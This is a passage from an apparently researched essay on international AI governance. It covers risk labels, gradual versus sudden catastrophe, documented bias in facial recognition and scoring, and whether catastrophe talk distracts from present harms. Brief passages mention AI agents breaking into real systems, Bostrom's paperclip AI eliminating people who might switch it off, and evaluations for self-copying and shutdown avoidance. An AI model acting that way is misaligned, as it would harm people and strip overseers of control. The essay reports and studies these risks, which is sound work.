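The record of voluntary agreements isn't encouraging. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. By March 2023, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice, and the rest faced no penalty. The G20 countries all support fairness in AI, but the principle is vague enough to suit both European restrictions on facial recognition and Chinese systems that recognise ethnicity.

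Overlapping bodies also allow forum shopping, in which a state or company chooses whichever body suits it best. Roberts and colleagues concede this, pointing out that at least four organisations write AI standards: ISO, IEC, ITU and the engineers' association IEEE. If customers accepted a certificate from any of the four, a company could pick the easiest, and stricter rules at the other three would make no difference.

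Regulators can limit this by saying which standards they accept, but they would then have to watch who writes those standards. The ITU adopted a standard for testing general-purpose models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading work to turn it into a testing system. Stokel-Walker reported that Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised. A regime complex favours whoever can afford to attend every meeting, which also puts poorer states and campaign groups at a disadvantage.

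Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp were less committed to either side in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), which Roberts and colleagues cite several times. They found that a central body could be more efficient and more powerful and might discourage forum shopping, but could be slow and brittle. A good central body covering a coherent set of problems might be worth having, though a bad one that states couldn't change might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for now and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate.

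The UN panel now provides some of the common expertise that Roberts and colleagues wanted, but WAICO and the American partnerships have since added new centres that may pursue conflicting aims. Roberts and colleagues suggested that the G20 could delegate work on AI to the OECD, as it has done with international tax. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would be a good time to try this. The United States and China are already G20 members, so neither would have to join a new body.

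### Setting conditions for buyers

Governments can also put pressure on companies whose home countries refuse to join. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. According to dpa-AFX, he counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the call's signatories, compared with six countries and ten companies two weeks earlier.

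Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. She also wanted the right to switch off an AI product as a condition of buying it. Losing Barbados as a customer might barely affect a developer's income, so Mottley would need other countries to make the same demand. As in the Veldonia example, the pressure depends on how much of a company's income the group controls.

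The European Union could make such a group hard to ignore. Roberts and colleagues describe the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape what companies do elsewhere because the companies want to keep selling in Europe. Buyers can also ask about work that never reaches the market. If Australia and the EU required prompt reports of incidents in internal tests, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach much sooner or risk losing customers in both places. The American government could retaliate, though, and its export controls have shown that it can cut off foreign users of a leading model.

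## What "near-term" and "long-term" risk mean

The founders of an international body have to decide which risks it should work on, regardless of who joins. People often describe this as a choice between near-term and long-term risks, although someone may study today's AI systems because of what those systems could do to society over fifty years.

### Four questions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers were using the two labels to answer four different questions:

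- Capabilities: Does the problem come from AI systems that exist now, or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: Does it affect society straight away, or far in the future?
- Certainty: Do researchers understand it fairly well, or is it still speculative?
- Extremity: Should people work on problems of every size, or give priority to those that could be especially large?

Capabilities and impacts are about time, while certainty and extremity are more like reasons for choosing one problem over another. The two reasons often conflict, because nobody has yet seen the largest harms AI might do. The computer scientist Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, appealed to extremity when it said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would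 affect more people more deeply.

The usual labels combine all four questions into a single spectrum, from well-understood problems that today's systems are causing now to enormous, speculative dangers that far more advanced systems might create in the distant future. But even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be 16 combinations, and the labels describe only two. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this may have led researchers to neglect the cases in between, such as how today's data-hungry systems could change ideas of privacy over decades, or what AI might do to a particular industry in five to ten years.

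The labels also cause people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe, later one of Ho's co-authors, and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't require it to arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether it was important, and possible, to do useful work on the danger now.

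### Five hard cases

The table places five cases on all four dimensions. The placements are judgements, and other people could reasonably move some of them.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A welfare system wrongly accuses claimants | Current, often simple | Immediate, but can last for years | High | Severe for families, limited in scale |
| People make fake sexual images | Current | Immediate, but can last for years | High | Severe for victims, possibly very many of them |
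| Autonomous weapons choose targets | Current and more advanced | From now to decades ahead | Mixed | From one death to a major war |
| AI agents break into real systems | The newest models | Immediate so far | High for past incidents, low for what comes next | Small so far, possibly extreme |
| Power slowly concentrates in a few firms | Current and more advanced | Mostly over decades | Moderate for the trend, low for the outcome | Possibly extreme and hard to reverse |

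A false accusation of fraud by the welfare system can leave a family in debt for years, and if officials keep the record, it may count against the family in later decisions. The system still looks "near-term" because its software may be simple and the harm starts at once. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers who assume current technology has only immediate effects may never ask whether its injustices could make inequality permanent. Fake sexual images can also do lasting harm, since they can circulate for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

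Autonomous weapons appear in discussions of both near-term and long-term risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that they are commonly cited as an example of a near-term issue, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of risks ranging from dangerous capabilities to existential threats, groups them with biological and cyber attacks.

In 2020, AI agents breaking into computers on their own would have seemed a speculative, long-term risk, but this has since happened in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents.

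Concentration of power is the hardest risk to classify as near-term or long-term, and people on both sides of the dispute consider it serious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists it with mass unemployment among the risks that build up gradually across society. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which argues that claims of existential risk lack evidence, calls it a real danger and says those claims distract the public from it.

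### Misleading words

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes other faults in the vocabulary, word by word. The paper first appeared in December 2023, after an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models had gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Critics complained that the letter put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing, and many people came to see two hostile camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety".

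Bristow and colleagues point out that discrimination, a standard "near-term" problem, will be around for the foreseeable future. The label can also make people who work on it sound short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters people who apply it to themselves. They say "long-term" is also probably inaccurate, because failures to control AI may cause serious harm within a decade, if they haven't already.

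Even the sceptical paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* gives misaligned superintelligence a timescale of "5-10+ years". In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The median expert in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, expected AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100. These dates are for when the AI might arrive, and a catastrophe might come later or never. But 2032 is only about one IPCC assessment cycle away, so an institution that postponed work on such risks because they were "long-term" might start too late.

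Bristow and colleagues also object to calling the camps "safety" and "ethics". If "safety" refers only to human extinction, a biased police system would not count as a safety problem, even for the people it harms. Limiting "ethics" to bias and fairness leaves out concern for future generations, which is itself a moral position. An international treaty on "AI safety" would therefore need to define the term, because governments could later read it as either including or excluding wrongful arrests.

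They also argue that two camps are far too few. Security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and people in poorer countries all have concerns of their own, and someone's view of extinction risk doesn't reliably predict their view on issues such as publishing a model's weights. Many members of both camps support the same regulations and worry that early design mistakes will be hard to undo. Some of the evidence for the dispute is hard to check because Bristow and colleagues withheld references to protect individuals.

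### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies existential catastrophes from AI by how they would happen. It defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. A catastrophe is decisive if a superintelligent system causes it abruptly. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes control of more and more resources and eliminates people because they might switch it off.

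In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance discourages dissent, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers then use AI to black out power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, people no longer trust one another enough to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

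Kasirzadeh's account draws the strongest link between present harms and extinction-level risks. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) had already argued that near-term problems affect how vulnerable society is to later dangers. Kasirzadeh argues that these problems can be part of the catastrophe itself, so a body that monitored only the largest models could miss it. She therefore proposes combining central oversight of advanced AI with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings.

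Gradual harm is also harder to notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot whose replies to a distressed user are each plausible and within the rules, but may still do harm over repeated conversations. An inspector who tested one reply at a time would miss any harm that builds up this way.

Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that every social harm could contribute to a collapse, so her argument gives a reason to address only some of them. A faulty welfare system could ruin thousands of families without making society much more fragile. Those families would still deserve protection, but a regulator that acted on present harms only when those harms raised the risk of collapse would not provide it.

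Whether accumulated damage would be permanent is also uncertain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that predicting severe disruption is a weaker claim than predicting extinction or another permanent outcome, since people may keep or rebuild what they need to recover. In reply to a similar objection, Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would last, because societies survived it.

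Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, whereas in practice people who saw these harms growing would protest, organise and change the rules. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries but assumes the overall trend is downward.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society can survive a shock of up to 100 units. Each year AI lowers that limit by 8, while courts, elections and repairs raise it by 5. After 17 years the limit has fallen to 49, and a blackout of 50 units, which the society could once have survived, causes a collapse. If public anger leads to reforms that raise the yearly repair to 8 units, the limit stays at 100. The argument depends on whether repair keeps up with damage, and nobody has measured either for AI. Jedlička's point is only partly reassuring, because he thinks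 resistance to AI could itself cause major social conflict.

People who worry about extinction have also long considered slow routes to catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes Bostrom's 2002 suggestion that humanity's core values might slowly erode, and that near-term choices could decide whether this happens. The paper itself describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems replace them, without a sudden takeover.

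### Facts, values and trust

Even without the labels, people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the estimates were 40% and 30%. Much of the gap therefore came from the time frame and what counted as a catastrophe.

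The two groups looked for events by 2030 that might narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was evaluators discovering dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet they expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, so the break-ins of 2026 might have moved them somewhat. The study had only 22 participants, and staff of its funder referred some of the worried group, so the figures are a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

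*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to compare the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It traces each disagreement about existential risk to its sources. About 40% of these sources concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values. This suggests that research could narrow the dispute over extinction. But the study compared optimists with pessimists about AI, and two people who agree on the odds of extinction can still disagree about whether to work on preventing it before working on discrimination.

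People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which risks to prioritise, because they hold different values. Suppose that correcting errors in medical AI would certainly save 10,000 lives, while a research programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the research saves 8,000 lives on average, fewer than the medical work. If survival would also allow 100 billion people to live in future, and they count equally, the research saves about 108,000 lives on average. Someone who gives future people equal weight might therefore choose the research, while someone who thinks we owe more to people alive now, or to the worst off, might choose the medical work. Someone might also refuse to base the decision on such a small probability.

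Longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, strengthens the case for preventing extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about the danger from AI would make work on poverty or global health more attractive by comparison. But a catastrophe within the next ten years would harm most people now alive, so one needn't be a longtermist to care about the risk. A scientific panel can estimate the odds of a catastrophe, but the members of an international body would have to bargain or vote over how much weight to give those odds.

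People also disagree about whose warnings to believe. Bristow and colleagues explain how talk of extinction can benefit AI companies by making their products seem powerful, attracting investors, and encouraging rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Those who fear extinction complain that critics attack their motives instead of answering their arguments. Researchers who study discrimination also have reasons for distrust, since some of them suffered professionally for raising the issue.

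Companies also profit when customers think their products are safe, so their reassurances need checking as much as their warnings do. Outside investigators can help, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in. They could also check claims that an AI system discriminates, and agencies' denials, if they were able to examine the system's decisions.

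## Present harms that a body for advanced AI would leave out

In October 2026 the Chicago Crusader, a newspaper for Black Chicagoans, supported a proposed American ban on superintelligence but added that "Black Chicago cannot wait on the end of the world". In July the governor of Illinois had signed what the paper calls the country's first law requiring independent AI audits. The audits start in 2028, and the editors complain that auditors will look only for catastrophic dangers, while nobody examines the software used in decisions about loans and arrests.

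Applied to international bodies, this complaint is the scope argument, which runs as follows:

1. The proposed bodies limit themselves to the most advanced models and to threats that cross borders.
2. Discrimination and everyday misuse do grave, documented harm, and they cross borders too.
3. No other body deals with them adequately.
4. The mandate therefore ranks victims unjustly, because it puts people who might suffer in a catastrophe ahead of people whom AI already harms.

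A narrow mandate isn't unjust in itself, because other institutions can protect people from biased or abusive AI. The complaint becomes serious if governments set up a body for advanced AI and never provide that protection elsewhere.

### What the texts cover

Ho and colleagues give no reason for leaving bias to domestic governments and companies. They cite a *Nature* editorial from June 2023 that takes the opposing view, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", but only to show that experts disagree about extinction.

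The words "bias", "discrimination" and "human rights" do not appear in the September 2026 Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The leaders wrote, however, that companies and governments must develop and use AI in line with international law, which includes human-rights treaties. A government that wanted to raise discrimination at the new institution could cite that sentence. The only inequality the leaders mention is the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

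The Paris Call also seems to leave out bias. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* quotes the signatories' aim of preventing "cascading systemic risks", but neither BetaKit nor ABC Color reports any commitment on discrimination. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the promise to clarify liability as protecting citizens "in case of large-scale damages". That might cover a benefits system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, though the drafters probably had cyberattacks in mind. The four civil-society signatories listed in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. Ifri is a French foreign-policy institute, the other three work on AI safety, and none is a human-rights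 group.

A body's remit can also narrow after it opens, as happened in Britain. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it planned for the institute to study effects on society, including bias, as well as dangerous capabilities. In the PoliticsHome article *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International already feared that the institute would concentrate on frontier models at the expense of present risks. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

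Nolan and Maryam were right about bias, but the institute still covered present harms caused by criminals. It set aside those caused by officials, employers and lenders.

Governments have also signed broader texts. Days before the renaming, an AI summit in Paris ended with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), which calls for "human rights based" AI and narrower inequalities. The actions announced included a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. None of these would help someone challenge a discriminatory decision. More than 60 signatories backed the statement, but Britain and the United States did not. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security sufficiently, according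 to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

Countries have made more progress on a separate text for children. At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026, dozens of them signed a Children First Declaration. President Macron said they had agreed that no AI system should reach children without prior testing, assessment and authorisation. On paper, that is stricter than anything in the Paris Call on frontier models. But the signatories plan to achieve concrete results by 2045, according to UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*. By then, every child now using a chatbot will be an adult. OpenAI, Anthropic and several safety organisations pledged €8 million for research on how AI affects children's development.

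The table sets six harms against the four bodies in the 2023 paper. Ho and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the entries are judgements based on the work the paper describes for each body.

| Harm | Commission on Frontier AI | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Frontier AI Collaborative | AI Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased scoring | Only if general-purpose models do it | Outside its main focus | Could supply models that suit neglected groups | Only as a form of unreliability |
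| Wrongful identification | No | No | No | No |
| Abusive imagery | Could assess it | Only if it counts as a significant global risk | Could help to identify misuse | Could make models harder to misuse |
| Exploited data labour | No | No | Only in its own contracts | No |
| Cyber or biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Could repair weaknesses, but might spread the danger | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Could help experts to prepare | Yes |

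All four bodies would leave out face-matching software because it isn't general-purpose, and data labour because most of it happens before there is a finished model to assess. Abusive imagery is a less clear case, since some of the most capable models now produce it. A body that chose what to cover by the type of model would include it, but one that chose by the size of the threat might not.

### Faces and scores

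Much of the best-known evidence about facial analysis software is now old. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The highest error rate for any of the programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

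Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test. The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31% and 23%. Public criticism apparently improved the named companies' products more than those of the rest of the industry.

Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, tested 189 recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When comparing two photographs, many of them wrongly declared a match 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. The gap varied a great deal between algorithms. Police usually search for one face in a whole database, and on that task some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable gap. The Chicago Crusader cites the 10 to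 100 range as if it applied to face recognition generally.

Good algorithms don't help if the police use a worse one. In December 2025 the British government released tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the facial recognition software that forces used to search the Police National Database. Some searches were for people who were not in the database, so any match was wrong. At a setting that let weaker matches through, the software gave a false match in 0.04% of these searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

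A false facial-recognition match leads to an arrest only if an officer believes it. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a facial-recognition search picked him out, though he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. They held him for more than two days. In January 2026 British police held Alvi Choudhury for almost ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. The police said officers had compared the images themselves after the software suggested him, but the suggestion may well have influenced their comparison.

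The Washington Post had found eight wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by January 2025. That is few in a country where police make millions of arrests a year, but the true number could be much higher because police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology.

Scoring systems affect many more people. A 2019 study in *Science* examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost and used that as a measure of illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this bias would have raised their share of the patients chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias required no intent to discriminate, and the algorithm did not use race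 as an input.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. The Chicago Crusader, citing an investigation by The Markup, says lenders using AI denied Black applicants 80% more often than comparable white applicants. The investigation examined mortgage decisions but not the software behind them, and it lacked the applicants' credit scores. It is much better evidence that lending is unequal than that AI causes the inequality.

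General-purpose models can be biased too, and not always against the groups people expect. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave several leading models résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race and gender. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Newer models may behave differently. A regulator therefore can't assume it knows which groups a system disadvantages, and has to test each system under realistic conditions.

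### Abusive images and hidden work

At the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised and could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. The number of victims is therefore unknown, but even a small fraction of 3 million images could involve many people.

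This harm crossed borders as easily as a cyberattack. An American company ran the model, and the users and victims could be anywhere. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. By the middle of January, X had restricted the feature. National and EU authorities got this result without a treaty, but only after the images had spread. It probably helped that several of them acted at once.

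AI companies often use contractors to hire people in poorer countries to sort and label training data. In 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers had read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, though their employer, Sama, gave a somewhat higher range. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. An audit of ChatGPT would not have revealed any of this, because the filter works the same whatever the workers earned.

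AI systems exported from one country can discriminate against people in another. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection algorithms that misdiagnose patients in poorer countries because developers trained them on rich-country data that did not represent darker skin or different patterns of disease. It also warns that European states using AI to judge asylum claims could send people back to persecution. The article gives no figures on how common either problem is.

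Policing is a more domestic problem. When New York officers arrest a New Yorker, the suspect, the database and the decision are all in one place. The evidence that present harms cross borders is much stronger for abusive imagery and data labour than for wrongful arrests.

### The case for national law

The usual reply to the scope argument is that national law should deal with discrimination. Courts already know how to handle claims from people who have lost a job or been jailed. In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom officers had arrested after a false facial recognition match, and to stop arresting people based on such matches alone. The tenant-screening company SafeRent paid $2.3 million over scores that penalised people with housing vouchers, according to the Chicago Crusader.

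The newspaper's other example is Michael Williams, a 65-year-old Chicagoan who spent nearly a year in jail based on an alert from a gunshot-detection system. The newspaper reports that the software had classified the noise as a firecracker before an employee relabelled it. In March 2026 the city paid him $500,000. An international body probably could not have judged cases like these better than a local court, which can question the officers and the employee.

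Global rules on discrimination could also turn out weak. More than 60 countries still criminalise same-sex relationships, and some governments use AI to watch ethnic minorities. A standard that all governments would sign might protect people less than the laws many countries already have. States can agree more easily that terrorists shouldn't get biological weapons. That is a reason to give a world body responsibility for preventing bioterrorism, even if discrimination is just as serious.

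Ho and colleagues had some reason to think that others were dealing with these harms. They mention two other international instruments that were in progress in 2023, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it says about discrimination | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Nobody, though all 193 members adopted it | States should prevent discriminatory results; nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | No penalties |
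| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it, including non-European ones | States must respect equality when they use AI and give victims a remedy | Leaves states much choice over how to deal with private companies |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU, including foreign suppliers | Suppliers must check high-risk systems for bias, including those used in hiring, credit and asylum | Does not cover systems sold only outside the EU |

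The convention's weakness was deliberate. Nolan and Maryam reported in 2023 that some states, including Britain and the United States, wanted to exclude the private sector and add loopholes for national security. The final text is a compromise whose rules apply to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

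The AI Act is much stronger because regulators can fine companies that break it. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. But EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for hiring, credit and asylum systems until December 2027, which limits what the Act can do about biased scoring until then.

### Where those laws stop

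Supporters of the scope argument can answer that exported systems escape these laws. The British police software with the large gap between white and Black faces came from Cognitec, a German company. The AI Act covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, so it can protect people in Britain only if the same product is also on sale there. A European company may even export a system that it could not legally sell at home. Britain had a national laboratory that could measure the gap, but a poorer country that bought the same software might never discover it.

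Most countries have some law that a victim could try to use. For example, the UN's trade and development agency counts more than 130 countries with data-protection laws. Far fewer have officials who can examine an AI system, and some governments prefer voluntary rules. Homeland Security News Wire notes that Singapore has no comprehensive AI statute, and that India's 2025 guidelines are non-binding and build on existing laws. It also says that the international texts all suffer from limited scope, exclusive membership, a lack of enforcement, or some combination of these.

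National protections can also disappear after an election. In PoliticsHome, Nolan and Maryam praised President Biden's 2023 executive order, which dealt with AI in housing, policing, healthcare and work, but warned that it was no substitute for binding law. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Data workers can find it hard to bring a foreign client to court. Kenyan content moderators who had reviewed Facebook posts through a contractor sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, and the moderators spent a year and a half establishing that they could have a trial before the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. Clients may also move their contracts elsewhere if a country sets stricter rules for this work.

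Ho and colleagues' reasoning about frontier models implies that this fear of being undercut makes data labour as much a matter for international rules as safety testing. But a body for advanced AI need not write those rules. The International Labour Organization has set labour standards for a century, and in 2025 its members began negotiating a convention on platform work, which could cover some people who label data online.

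No international body is clearly responsible for wrongful identification or biased scoring. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest, but its members meet only to discuss how they apply it, and these meetings have no power to fine a company or inspect its software. The claim that nobody deals adequately with present harms is strongest for these harms, at least for people in countries without a capable regulator. A European job applicant or an American tenant has a much better chance of a remedy.

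Adding discrimination to one of the 2026 declarations would have done little to change this. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology-law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents of the Paris Call but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Someone accused of fraud by a faulty system could not enforce a voluntary promise about fairness. They would need an official with the power to demand the system's records, and most states that lack such an official are too poor to appoint one without outside help.

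## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Giving officials the power to examine biased systems takes money and law-making time. Many critics say that talk of catastrophe uses up both. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, the co-author of *Gender Shades*, wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This is the distraction argument, and it has three premises:

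1. Attention, money and law-making time are limited.
2. Concern with catastrophe takes a large share of them.
3. Without that concern, the share would have gone to present harms.

In July 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers described in Noema magazine how attention to AI catastrophe could draw attention away from present harms. Institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. But the attention might be drawn from subjects unrelated to AI, and worry about one danger of a technology can make people more curious about its other dangers.

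### What the critics say

*Nature* concluded in a June 2023 editorial that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, said the same month that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called for research into real harms instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks" in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023).

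The argument returned in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Gebru and Bender replied in an MIT Technology Review article, which the Turkish site Bianet translated (Gebru and Bender, in *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*). They describe a pattern in which a company makes a dramatic announcement, the press covers it excitedly, and the specialists who later check the claim get much less coverage. For example, mathematicians were stunned when OpenAI announced that its model had solved long-open problems, but later found the results less new than they had seemed. Gebru and Bender say that claims that a dangerous superintelligence is about to appear rest on neither sound science nor engineering practice.

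Gebru told CNN that hypothetical scenarios draw attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. In November she discussed the environmental damage from data centres with the journalist Gil Duran (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*).

Bender complained to Prospect that journalists treat people inside the industry as experts and put its critics in a "sceptics box". In the same article, Jack Stilgoe of University College London fears that regulators who plan for a fantasy will "lose sight of where the real power lies".

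### Public concern

Attention is the easiest of the three resources to study, because researchers can ask people what worries them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about catastrophe, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

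The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the distraction argument. But the drop just missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The drop did not recur in the third and largest study, whose participants also thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophes.

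The paper's title claims more than these experiments can support. Participants gave their ratings after reading five headlines, which may have a different effect from months of news. They could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas a finance minister has to choose among them. Hoes put it more carefully when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

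Catastrophic risks may also attract less public attention than present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, found that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public pressure, and that people worried more about AI when messages concerned jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before the break-ins of 2026, which made the larger dangers easier to imagine.

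### Coverage and money

Critics have good examples of lopsided coverage. Prospect reports that when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026 that a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." But credulous interviews like this one don't show that stories about discrimination became rarer, or would otherwise have become more common, as the distraction argument requires.

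*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Google searches as evidence that attention to catastrophe doesn't distract from present harms. Search interest in AI ethics grew or held steady after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Copyright was the one present harm that may have lost searches. But search data can't show what would have happened without the warnings, because the release of ChatGPT was drawing people to every subject connected with AI.

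Grants from the Ford Foundation, a large funder of work on present harms, point the same way:

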